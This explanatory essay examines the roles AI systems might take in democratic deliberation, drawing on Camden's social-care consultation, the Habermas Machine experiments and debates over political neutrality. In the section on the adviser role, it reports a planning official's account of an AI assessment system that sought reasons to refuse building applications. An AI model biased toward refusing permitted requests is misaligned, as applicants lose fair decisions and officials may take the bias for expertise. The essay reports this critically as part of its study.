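# The standing of AI systems in democratic deliberation

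## What does it mean for an AI system to have standing in a public decision?

Standing in a public decision is a recognised claim to take part in it in a given role, for example to be heard, answered or counted. A resident has standing in her council's decisions because they bind her, and a councillor has it because residents elected him. Whether an AI system could have standing, and on what grounds, depends a good deal on the job people give it. Most of the AI systems used in democratic deliberation, the public discussion that comes before a decision, are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Public bodies use them to summarise consultations. Researchers have built models that draft statements for citizens to endorse and, in trials, models that give opinions on behalf of absent people. Political theorists, engineers and officials disagree about how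 far such uses should go, and much of their disagreement concerns standing.

### One consultation, six roles

The London borough of Camden is a useful example. From September 2025 to March 2026, its council asked residents about adult social care, the help with daily life that people may need in old age, illness or disability. At the launch, Camden Council (2025) promised to use "the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a chance to shape decisions. According to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), more than 1,200 people answered one question online, about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. The Sortition Foundation, which selects citizens by lottery, then invited 50 of those who had offered to do more, and 41 came. They heard from experts, ranked ten priorities and proposed actions. Over 550 residents commented on the interim findings. Thirty panel members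 then returned to write down what they expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Support for these expectations ranged from 83 to 97 per cent across the five areas.

AI did little of this work. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, a program that answered panellists' questions from a fixed library of documents. The council also set aside an algorithm's predictions of where residents would agree, because it could not resolve technical queries with the supplier. But suppose that Camden had a capable language model and could give it any job.

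As a *tool*, the model would sort the 2,235 priorities that residents submitted into themes, for officials who read the result and take responsibility for it. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* describes something similar that its social workers have tried. They record conversations with residents, and a program called Magic Notes produces a summary and a list of actions. A tool has no standing in the decision, and its use is justified if it is accurate and someone can check its output against the originals.

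A *mediator* drafts a group statement, a text meant to express what all the participants can endorse. It would read what each of the thirty panellists wrote about, say, who should pay for care, draft a statement, and then write a new draft in response to their criticisms. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, works this way. An AI mediator has no position of its own, but it has more influence than a tool because the group comes to see its own view in the mediator's words. Two drafts can both be accurate even if one opens with the homeowners' worries and the other mentions them only in a subordinate clause. So a mediator also has to treat the participants fairly, and they have to be free to reject its drafts.

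An *adviser* recommends. The panel's top-ranked action was for the council to bring more care in-house, and a model in this role might tell councillors whether to do it. Councillors would be justified in listening if the model were competent and they could question its grounds and consult someone else. *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, told a London Assembly committee that a system built by an unnamed company to assess building applications had a "personality" and looked for a problem so that it could refuse permission. This is one man's recollection of three or four applications, but he recognised the leaning because he had spent years reading human officers' reports, and a less experienced reader might have mistaken it for expertise.

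Eleven of the 41 panellists did not return for the last phase. The council chose not to replace them because newcomers would have missed the earlier learning, and the share of Asian residents on the panel fell from 17 to 13 per cent. A model could serve as a *delegate* for an absent panellist. It would predict how she would rank the final proposals from what she had said in the autumn, and the organisers would count that ranking as hers. The delegate's standing would come only from the panellist, so the justification for using it must be that she agreed to it, that it reproduces her views faithfully, and that she can end the arrangement.

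As a *partner in deliberation*, the model would take part in its own right. It would argue for a view, the residents would owe it an answer, and they could hold it to account as they would each other. However useful it is, it would qualify for this role only if it could give reasons and answer for them. Some theorists would also ask whether it has anything to lose.

Last, the model could be the *decision-maker* and set Camden's care strategy itself. That takes public authority, meaning the right to make decisions that bind others, and not only the ability to make good ones. Even if the model forecast the demand for care better than any official, residents would still deserve some account of why they must live with its plan. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which rules on complaints about care in England, won't give AI this role. In *Introducing the new virtual assistant*, which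 presents an AI system that answers the public's questions, the ombudsman promises that every decision will still come from "a real person, properly informed and accountable".

The same program could fill all six roles. Its role depends on what people do with its output, so the role can change without anybody announcing it. If councillors read only the summary, the tool has become an adviser. Lazar and Manuali (2024) go further in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, observing that summarising is, in the extreme case, a way of deciding, because it turns many different inputs into one output. Human staff have this power too, as when Camden's project team merged 142 proposed actions into 71. Lazar and Manuali found engineers using language models to summarise, aggregate opinions, represent individuals and facilitate discussion. They think models should be kept well away from formal democratic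 decisions and can do more good in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account.

### Giving reasons and counting votes

Deliberative democracy is the view that a public decision is legitimate partly because the people bound by it, or people representing them, exchanged reasons about it as equals. This view gives the council a reason to convene a panel instead of sending out a ballot. On the simplest view of democracy, a ballot would be enough, because a fair decision gives each citizen's preferences the same weight and picks the option with the most support.

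Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher the DeepMind system is named after, held that a norm's validity depends on whether everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where only the better argument counts. Joshua Cohen, an American philosopher, applied a similar test to institutions, whose outcomes he considered legitimate if equals could reach free and reasoned agreement on them. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two American political theorists, expected less agreement. They held that moral disagreement will last, that citizens therefore owe one another reasons the other side could accept, and that their decisions should stay open to challenge.

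A question from a Camden panellist, reported in Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), shows the difference: should someone have to sell their house to get social care? A ballot would count the votes on each side, but it would not require a homeowner who fears losing her life's savings to listen to a tenant whose taxes would help protect an inheritance he will never have, or require him to answer her. Deliberative democrats think that such an exchange may change both their minds, and that whoever loses the vote has been treated better for having had it.

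Deliberation can still end in a vote, as the Camden panel's did. The panel itself had set 73 per cent as the level that would count as consensus. Deliberation also differs from negotiation, in which parties trade concessions according to their strength. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) lists voting, negotiation and deliberation as distinct ways of reaching political decisions.

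*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) sets demanding conditions for deliberation: participants need relevant information and a roughly equal hearing, they must aim at the common good rather than at advantage, and others must be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion. Camden met these conditions in part. The council admits that some groups ran out of time before they could resolve their differences, so a high vote for an expectation may hide an unresolved disagreement.

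### Why deliberation stays small

Deliberation of this kind usually takes place in a citizens' assembly, a small group of citizens, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. The assembly that met in the Scottish city of Dunfermline in early 2026 had 31 members, according to LSE Consulting's *Dunfermline New City Assembly*.

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, attributes the small size to a tension between three goals: participation (as many people as possible take part), deliberation (they consider the issue thoughtfully) and political equality (each voice counts the same). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how familiar methods fall short of these goals. A mass vote secures participation and equality but does not require voters to think about the issue. An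 online forum can have many participants and real discussion, but unequal access and organised interests distort it. Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public meets to discuss an issue, protect equality and deliberation but are hard to extend to large numbers of people.

Camden faced the tension at each stage. Residents in the opening phase spent 11 minutes on average, while the thirty who finished the last phase had 12 hours of sessions. The opening phase was open to anyone aged 16 or over, and 67 per cent of those who took part were women. A lottery corrected for such imbalances on the panel, but it could draw only from the nearly 800 people who had expressed an interest. Even with 41 people, the size of the group limited the depth of discussion. When the panel had 71 ideas to rank, the software limited each discussion to ten minutes and eliminated ideas round by round,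 so some participants never discussed some of the ideas. The council later called the ranking premature.

AI can help with deliberation because much of the work is reading submissions, finding what they have in common and drafting a text, which a language model does in seconds. Weinberg expects this to allow structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people rather than dozens. He also describes how it may fail. If 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put those 200 comments under a general heading such as "community impact" or omit them.

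Better summaries would not settle a deeper doubt about whether collecting people's views amounts to deliberation. A machine that can process ten thousand submissions eases Fishkin's tension considerably if deliberation requires only that every view gets its due weight in the final text. But if citizens must hear and answer one another, sending in submissions is not enough. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that led the trial that included Camden's consultation, leans towards this more demanding view. It puts the relationships between participants at the heart of deliberation, and notes that several panellists wanted to see each other's faces during the audio-only discussions. In *We Care* (2026), a paper for its cabinet of leading councillors, Camden Council credits outreach and trusted community groups with the turnout, and concludes that technology alone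 guarantees neither scale nor meaningful engagement.

### Neutral, entitled, authorised

People who argue about AI in politics often confuse three questions: whether the system is neutral, whether it has a claim to take part, and whether it may decide. The answer to one does not determine the others, and the same is true for human beings. A woman whose mother depends on a care worker is not neutral about care workers' pay, but she has as strong a claim to be heard on it as anyone in the borough. The stopwatch that limits each speaker to two minutes is neutral between them but has no claim to take part. An ombudsman may rule on a complaint about care without being affected by it, while the resident who complained has a right to be heard but not to decide her own case.

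Likewise, if tests established that a language model favours neither side on who should pay for care, that would be a good reason to let it draft the group's statement but no reason to give it a seat. Bias is a strong objection to a mediator and a weaker one to an adviser whose leaning everyone knows. Bias alone would not rule a system out as a participant, because human participants are biased too. If some future system had interests that people ought to weigh, it might deserve a hearing, but that would not give it the authority to bind Camden, just as it would not give thirty residents that authority.

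### Who makes the choices

Whether a model is neutral, and whether the public controls it, depends partly on how people made it. Engineers first train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on vast quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At this stage the model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly scored outputs more likely. Lazar and Manuali describe how this further training teaches the model to summarise, converse and keep to norms of behaviour. Whoever puts the model to work adds a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, or trains it again for the task. Different people make the choices at these steps. The developer selects the texts and decides what earns a high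 score, which includes deciding when the model should take sides on a disputed matter. Summerfield and colleagues call that decision difficult, and some developers have sought the public's views on it. The supplier of a civic tool usually writes the prompt. A council may get to approve the prompt, as Camden did with Magic Notes, but residents have no part in any of these choices unless somebody arranges it.

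Democratic control is the public's effective power to set the question, choose and replace the system, see how it reached its output, and reject or change that output. A public can have only some of these powers, as it did in Camden.

The council picked the subject, and residents could influence the inquiry only later, when the council asked them what the panel should consider next. They had even less say over which systems were used. Demos selected the technology, with a grant from Google's charitable arm, and the council records that it had no part in deciding which products to try. The council had held two workshops where residents saw demonstrations and suggested conditions for the use of AI, but residents did not choose the systems. After the autumn sessions, the organisers dropped KnowMore and the discussion platform, and the panel finished its work on Zoom.

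The council could not explain how the consensus algorithm reached its results, so it sensibly declined to rely on them. It now says it will look for open-source tools it can customise. That would help officials and outside experts more than ordinary residents, who are unlikely to read code. Weinberg suggests a more modest remedy, which is to show each participant how the system categorised her contribution and let her flag mistakes. He also warns that a few private firms control most of the infrastructure and decide, without a public mandate, which voices to surface and how to frame the trade-offs.

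The panellists had real power over their own text, which they drafted, revised and could amend before the vote, but elected councillors decided what happened to it afterwards. The paper that went to the cabinet on 6 July 2026 contained no request for a formal decision on the findings, and the cabinet resolved that they "be noted", according to the copy of its decision in Open Government Network's *We Care* (2026). The council says the findings will feed into its next care strategy, due for approval during 2027, and has promised to call the participants back in autumn 2026 to tell them what it has done with their work.

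## How does a language model mediate between citizens, and how well does it do?

The Habermas Machine works in writing, much like a mediator who meets each side of a dispute in private before putting a proposal to everyone. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system and their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built it on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, and collected their data between January and August 2023. A mediator built today would use a much stronger model, so the results are better evidence about the procedure than about how well current models can draft proposals.

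### From private opinions to a shared text

A session takes up a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants, usually five, each have five minutes to write a private paragraph giving an opinion and, generally, a reason for it. A generative model then uses these paragraphs to write sixteen candidate statements for the group. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on opinions from earlier groups, together with group statements that participants had rated highly.

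A smaller model, the personalised reward model, then predicts how each participant would rank the sixteen. It takes one person's paragraph and one candidate, and gives the candidate a score. The researchers trained it on rankings by earlier participants, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model to connect scores with choices:

probability that a person prefers X to Y = e^s(X) / (e^s(X) + e^s(Y))

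Here s(X) is the score of statement X for that person. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The system then treats the predicted rankings as ballots, counts them using a rule called the Schulze method, and keeps the winning statement. It repeats this procedure to get several winning statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks one. Each participant then writes a private criticism of that statement. The system uses the opinions, the winning statement and the criticisms to produce a new set of statements, and the participants rank again. Finally, they choose between the best first draft and the best revision. The whole round takes about fifteen minutes.

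Participants have the final say, but only over statements that have already won a hidden election based on predictions of their preferences. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 essay on AI mediation that this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. That may also be why the researchers found evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that they gave instructions but no special training, did worse than their own system.

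### Nine people and three statements

Combining rankings can be difficult because majorities can contradict one another. Suppose nine Camden residents rank three statements on whether people should have to sell their homes to pay for care. Under statement A, taxes would cover the cost. Under B, no one would pay more than a set amount over a lifetime. Under C, the council could recover the cost from the home after its owner dies. Four residents rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B.

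Six of the nine therefore put A above B, seven put B above C, and five put C above A. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever statement wins, more than half the group would have preferred one of the others.

The Schulze method handles this by counting indirect victories as well as direct ones. A beats B and B beats C, so there is a route from A to C even though A loses to C head to head. A route's strength is the smallest majority along it. For each pair of statements, the method finds the strongest route in each direction and compares the two.

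| Pair | Strongest route one way | Strongest route back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 (the smaller of 7 and 5) | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 (the smaller of 6 and 7) | C to A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 (the smaller of 5 and 6) | B |

A wins because it is ahead of both its rivals. Every route to A includes the 5-to-4 majority for C over A, the narrowest of the three, so neither rival can reach A with a strength above 5. This result disappoints the five people who preferred C to A, but a win for B would have disappointed the six who preferred A to B, and a win for C would have disappointed the seven who preferred B to C.

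Tessler and colleagues chose a rule of this kind because it stops near copies of a statement from splitting the vote. When one model writes sixteen statements, several are likely to be nearly the same. If the nine residents each voted for their favourite, A would win with 4 votes to 3 and 2. If a near copy of A were added and A's four supporters divided evenly between the two, B would win with 3. Under the Schulze method, either A or its copy would still win.

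The method also uses only the order of people's preferences. In 2022, some of the same researchers built a predecessor that used predicted strengths of support, either weighting everyone's equally or considering only the most dissatisfied person's. Tessler and colleagues point out in the essay that this approach assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate.

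A counting rule can't correct inaccurate ballots, though, and the ballots in the hidden election are the reward model's guesses about what residents prefer. If the model wrongly predicted that two of A's four supporters preferred B, then B would beat A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, and would win outright. The residents could not correct the mistake when they voted themselves if A was no longer among the statements on offer. The essay therefore treats accurate prediction as a requirement of fairness. A language model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English than for people who write in standard English, and their ballots would then be less likely to reflect their views.

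### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to be its mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but the difference in endorsement remained when the researchers controlled for length.

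The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Its advantage in speed was clearer, since it needed seconds and they needed several minutes.

In the three main sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the statement revised after their criticism to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have liked the revision only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers asked another 245 people to write criticisms and then showed them statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the criticisms and one that had not. These people ranked the statements that drew on their criticisms above those that did not.

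The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average rise amounts to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share whose members all ended up on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Participants said that their view had not changed in 60 per cent of the rounds, and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent.

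The cause of the movement is less certain. In a further 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their division did not shrink, so reading what others think is evidently not enough. But these people did not talk to each other either, so the comparison cannot show that the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. The effect also does not seem specific to AI. When a group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, it converged to a similar degree, which suggests that the procedure of private opinions and a common draft caused the convergence. Whether convergence is the right aim is disputed, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

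Paid volunteers from an online platform supplied most of this evidence. For a harder test, the Sortition Foundation, which later recruited Camden's panel, selected 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. They met online for three weekly sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Views within their groups converged too, and on five of the questions there was some evidence that opinion moved the same way across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted drafts had caused the shifts.

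The exercise described as a virtual citizens' assembly had no expert witnesses and no period of study. The machine does not check facts, so a group's statement may repeat a false belief its members share. The experiments test how well a machine can combine people's existing opinions, which is only part of what an assembly is for.

### Whose views reach the draft

A statement can win support without being faithful to what people wrote. Participants never saw each other's paragraphs, so they could tell only whether the statement included their own points. Their votes are therefore weak evidence on whether the machine drops minority views, and the researchers looked for other evidence.

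A group of 155 outsiders judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, who were amateurs with a financial incentive to do well. They also found the machine's statements better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements were a fair summary or included the minority's view.

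The researchers also measured how much weight the drafts gave to each side. They used a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each question they drew a line from a sentence rejecting the proposal to a sentence accepting it, and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated what mixture of the members' opinions would put the group statement where it was. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions carried a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, almost exactly its share. In the revised drafts the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first draft pleases most of the majority, the minority criticises it, and the machine responds to the criticism.

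That is good evidence against the fear that such a system simply writes down what the majority thinks, but it has three limits. The first is that the figures are averages. An average weight of 0.29 could come from a weight of 0.50 in one group and 0.08 in another. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the researchers observed minorities' influence on the winning statement across their experiments, but that the system does not guarantee this influence to any particular group.

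The line is also a rough measure, since an opinion's place on it explained about 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

More seriously, it measures positions and leaves out reasons. Suppose two people oppose selling homes to pay for care, one because he wants to leave his house to his children and the other because her disabled brother lives in hers. They would fall at nearly the same point on the line. A draft that mentioned only inheritance could give their side its full weight and still leave out the brother. The woman would not count as a minority either if most of the group agreed with her conclusion. Weinberg's worry about the 200 comments from one immigrant neighbourhood is similar, because a summary may leave out a particular consideration, whichever side it supports. To test for that, someone would have to list the reasons people gave and check which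 ones appear in the text.

Although the drafts moved towards the minority, people's opinions moved on balance towards the majority. About 77 per cent of the discussions in the main experiments began with a disagreement. The larger side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the discussions, and the smaller side in 20 to 26 per cent. This need not be a bad sign, since people may yield more readily once they see that the statement takes account of them. But an organiser who cites the weight of 0.36 as proof that dissenters did well should also report how their numbers changed.

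Camden used a different check: it showed an interim summary to people who had not written it. According to Camden Council, voluntary sector organisations recognised most of what residents had said but thought the summary gave too little emphasis to prevention and early support. Comparing the summary with the submissions would not have revealed that gap, because few residents had raised the subject.

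### A set of statements instead of one

If one statement cannot represent everybody fairly, a system could produce several. This is the idea behind generative social choice, which Fish and others developed. Social choice is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It usually starts from a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can write new ones. According to *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI delegates, Fish and others show how to select a slate of statements that is guaranteed to represent people's free-form opinions proportionally.

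Proportion here means roughly what it does in parliamentary elections. If thirty panellists are to have a slate of three statements, any ten who share a view are enough to claim one. The other twenty cannot outvote them, as they could if the panel had to settle on one text. This guarantee also differs from the results on minority weight because it applies to every large enough group, not just on average.

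A slate can still leave out small minorities. Weinberg's 200 commenters are 2 per cent of his 10,000, so proportionality would entitle them to a statement only if the slate had fifty, which is more than most councillors will read. A slate also leaves more of the decision to whoever receives it. Three statements about who should pay for care would show Camden's cabinet how opinion divides, but the cabinet would then have to choose between them or find the compromise itself. That may be an advantage when the purpose is to inform officials, but one statement is more useful for a jury or a negotiation, where people have to sign the same document.

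Some platforms don't use a draft. On Pol.is and Remesh, participants submit short statements and respond to other people's, usually by voting, and the software groups people whose responses are alike. This is a good way to find where participants disagree. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues object that this method makes little use of the reasons people give.

All these systems save the mediator's time by processing opinions quickly, but this does not make the opinions better considered. *Habermolt* points out that participants must still spend time reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops.

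### Help before the discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model an earlier and smaller role. Before the discussion, the model talks with each participant for seven minutes. It asks what they think, what they know, what they are only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. It keeps its replies to two or three sentences and suggests that participants who ask for a fact look it up. Participants then talk in groups of three in a text chat without AI, and the model writes nothing on the group's behalf.

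The trial, published by Li and colleagues in October 2026, involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. They discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of live facial recognition. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of preparation: talking to the AI system, answering much the same questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. The written exercise makes this a strong design because it separates the effect of conversation from the effect of merely stopping to think.

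The researchers measured the quality of the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists devised for parliamentary debates. Discussions score higher when participants justify their positions, refer to the common good, respect groups and opposing arguments, and try to build agreement. Groups that had talked to the AI system scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. About 62 per cent of the AI groups did better than the median video group, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups.

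In groups whose members started on opposite sides, the preparation's advantage over the video rose to 0.38. In groups where nobody opposed the policy, or nobody supported it, the preparation had no detectable effect. This is encouraging because people mostly need public deliberation when they disagree.

However, Gemma 4, the language model that had held the conversations, also awarded the marks, and it might give higher marks to a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its marks with those of another Google model and had people check 108 of the messages, and they report good agreement. Scoring by human coders who did not know which group was which would be a better check. Although the total score rose, the separate improvements over the video groups in justification, respect for counterarguments and consensus-building were each too small to rule out chance.

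The effects on attitudes were smaller and mostly short-lived. After the conversation, people reported 0.15 standard deviations more empathy for their opponents than those who had written alone, and a better grasp of their opponents' reasons. Once everyone had taken part in a discussion, most of these differences disappeared, but the difference in empathy remained. By the end, participants in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount, though those who had talked to the AI system had made more of that change before the discussion. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the system does not steer people. That inference has limits, but it is reasonable because neither the total change in opinion nor its direction differed between conditions.

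Their results are also relevant to the Habermas Machine. When people who had watched the video and received no help from AI talked to each other, the distance between the most extreme opinions in their groups shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. After the AI conversation, it shrank by 0.56 points. These figures can't be compared directly with the Habermas Machine results, because the questions, countries and measures differ. But they suggest that ordinary discussion reduces division by itself, and that comparing the machine with groups who only read one another's opinions was too easy a test.

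### Camden's discussion rooms

Experiments of this kind last about an hour and don't decide any policy. Waves, a €1 million trial that Demos ran with Camden and other partners, tried similar technology on a real policy. The organisers hoped it would make it easier, cheaper and quicker for people to have their say, find areas of consensus and work through trade-offs, according to *Waves*, a page on the website of the British civic technology charity mySociety.

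In some of the panel's small-group discussions, a trained facilitator led the conversation. In the rest, residents largely ran it themselves, and the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. If the second arrangement works, a council can hold as many conversations at once as it likes, because it no longer needs a facilitator for each. Demos reports that residents struggled at first and some groups sat in silence, but that they improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 per cent said they had the opportunity to share their ideas, although a participant in one group noticed that two people "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several residents found ten or fifteen minutes too long, though a conversation with a trained facilitator rarely dries up so soon. Demos concludes that it is still unclear how well the second arrangement works.

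The percentages are based on people's judgments of their own opportunities to contribute, not on how much they contributed. A record of how long each person spoke under each arrangement would be more informative.

Camden's other results are harder still to attribute to the technology. In the opening phase, 59 per cent of participants had never taken part in a council decision, and in the final phase 83 per cent of the panel reported a significant shift in how they saw their role in social care. The trial also included outreach workers, expert speakers and twelve hours of discussion, so although the figures are impressive for a local consultation, it is impossible to tell from them what the same effort would have achieved without the software. Camden Council still prefers to hold such events at least partly in person. The trial can show what goes wrong when a council uses these tools with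 real residents, which laboratory studies seldom do.

### How people react to the mention of AI

Camden advertised its consultation with a promise about the power of AI. That promise may have attracted some residents and put off others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested how such information affects people. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 Germans selected to match the adult population. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or spotting disruption. The descriptions assigned three tasks, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to humans.

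People were less interested in taking part when AI facilitated the discussion, and they expected it to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It was small, at 0.30 points for interest and 0.29 for expected quality, or roughly 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. Respondents were especially reluctant to let AI summarise, organise arguments and combine opinions, the main tasks of a system like the Habermas Machine. They minded AI fact-checking much less, although current systems are arguably worse at it.

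The average combines opposite responses. People who saw large benefits in AI were more willing to join a deliberation that used it than one run by humans, while people who saw large risks were much less willing.

The two studies probably reached different results because they asked about different things. The British participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, read and compared two texts about their own opinions. The German respondents judged a procedure from a short description and never tried it. Knowing that AI wrote the statements is less likely to explain the difference, because Tessler and colleagues told their participants that an algorithm generated the group statements and do not describe the comparison with human mediators as blind. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more favourable, but they point out that someone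 who opens an invitation to a citizens' assembly has no such experience.

The British participants had also all agreed to take part. An experiment on people who have already joined can measure how they like the mediator, but it provides no evidence about those who would have refused. This is a practical problem for assemblies that want to use AI. Organisers correct for uneven recruitment by balancing the sample on characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that attitudes to AI do not follow the familiar divides in participation, such as education, so a panel could match the census in every respect and still lack people who distrust the technology. Those are the people most likely to question a machine's draft. Organisers could measure this loss by sending out two versions of the invitation, only one of which mentions AI, and comparing who accepts.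 Leaving AI out of every invitation might fill more seats, but it would withhold a fact that many residents would want to know before they agreed to come.

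## Can a language model be politically neutral?

People who distrust a machine's draft often suspect that the machine is biased. Political neutrality means not favouring one side of a dispute, and few people would object to a neutral mediator. But people disagree about what counts as favouring a side, so a model can be neutral by one definition and biased by another.

### Four definitions

The simplest definition of a neutral model is one that holds no political view, or at least never expresses one. Researchers have often tested for this by giving models political quizzes written for people. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) objects that these quizzes have their own biases and that people seldom ask a chatbot to choose from a list of answers. A model could also meet the definition by refusing every political question, but it would then be useless to a group that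 has to settle such a question.

A stricter version of neutrality would forbid a model to change anyone's mind. Engineers could measure how conversations with a model shift people's voting intentions, and train the model until the shift was zero. Stray (2025) explains in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that this training would reward the model for hiding or lying about facts that ought to change people's minds.

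Equal treatment is easier to test. A model that will write a joke about one party's leader should write an equally sharp one about the other's. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give the example of asking a model how it feels about Donald Trump and then about Barack Obama, and expecting similar sentiment. Equivalent requests are hard to find, since two politicians with different records may deserve different answers.

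Other people care mainly that a model gets the facts right, whichever side they help. In October 2026 an American non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots and search tools on voters' questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Such a mistake could prevent supporters of either party from voting, so an inaccurate model need not be partisan. But a model that gets its facts right can still be partisan because, as Stray points out, there are plenty of ways to deceive people with true facts.

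Finally, a neutral model might be one whose answers people on all sides accept as fair. Testing for neutrality in this sense means asking readers to judge the answers rather than analyzing the text itself.

Two definitions of neutrality, equal treatment and accuracy, can conflict. Suppose a council spent more on care this year than last. One resident asks a model for a speech attacking the council for cutting the care budget, and another asks for a speech praising it for raising the budget. Equal treatment would require the model to write both speeches or neither. Accuracy would require it to write the speech of praise and tell the other resident that the budget rose. If supporters of one party made more false claims than supporters of the other, a model that put accuracy first would turn down that party's requests more often. This pattern would look like bias to anyone who counted the refusals,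 even though each one was correct.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a rule for controversial topics that he calls maximum equal approval. A model's answer should have the approval of the same percentage of people on each side, and that percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. Stray describes the rule as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

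Suppose someone asks a model whether people should have to sell their homes to pay for care. Of the people who say no, 80 per cent approve of answer X, compared with 40 per cent of those who say yes. For answer Y, the figures are 60 per cent and 58 per cent. The gap between the sides is 40 points for X and 2 points for Y, so Y ranks higher under the rule.

A rule that averaged the results for the two sides would favour X, by 60 per cent to 59. A rule that counted everyone equally would also favour X if those who say no made up 70 per cent of the population, because X would please 68 per cent of people and Y only 59. Stray's rule gives each side the same weight, whatever its size, because it is meant to produce an answer that both sides can trust.

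Equality is not enough by itself, because a refusal to answer that 20 per cent of each side approved of would be perfectly equal. So the rule has two steps. It first discards any answer that some other answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. Economists call the set that remains the Pareto frontier. X and Y both belong to it, since each pleases one side more than the other answer does, while the refusal drops out. Among the remaining answers, the rule selects the one with the smallest gap:

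choose the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' levels of approval. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) also consider two other versions, one that compares the ratio of the two levels and one that makes the lower level as high as possible. They show that if small changes in wording can shift approval smoothly, one answer on the frontier has exactly equal approval from both sides, and all three versions select it.

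Equality can mean giving up some approval, though. Suppose there is another answer, V, which 75 per cent of one side and 57 per cent of the other approve of. Replacing Y with V would win over 15 more people in every hundred on one side and lose one in every hundred on the other, but all three versions would still choose Y. That seems too strict for a single answer. It makes more sense for a source that people will consult for years, because one side would notice if the answers always suited the other side better.

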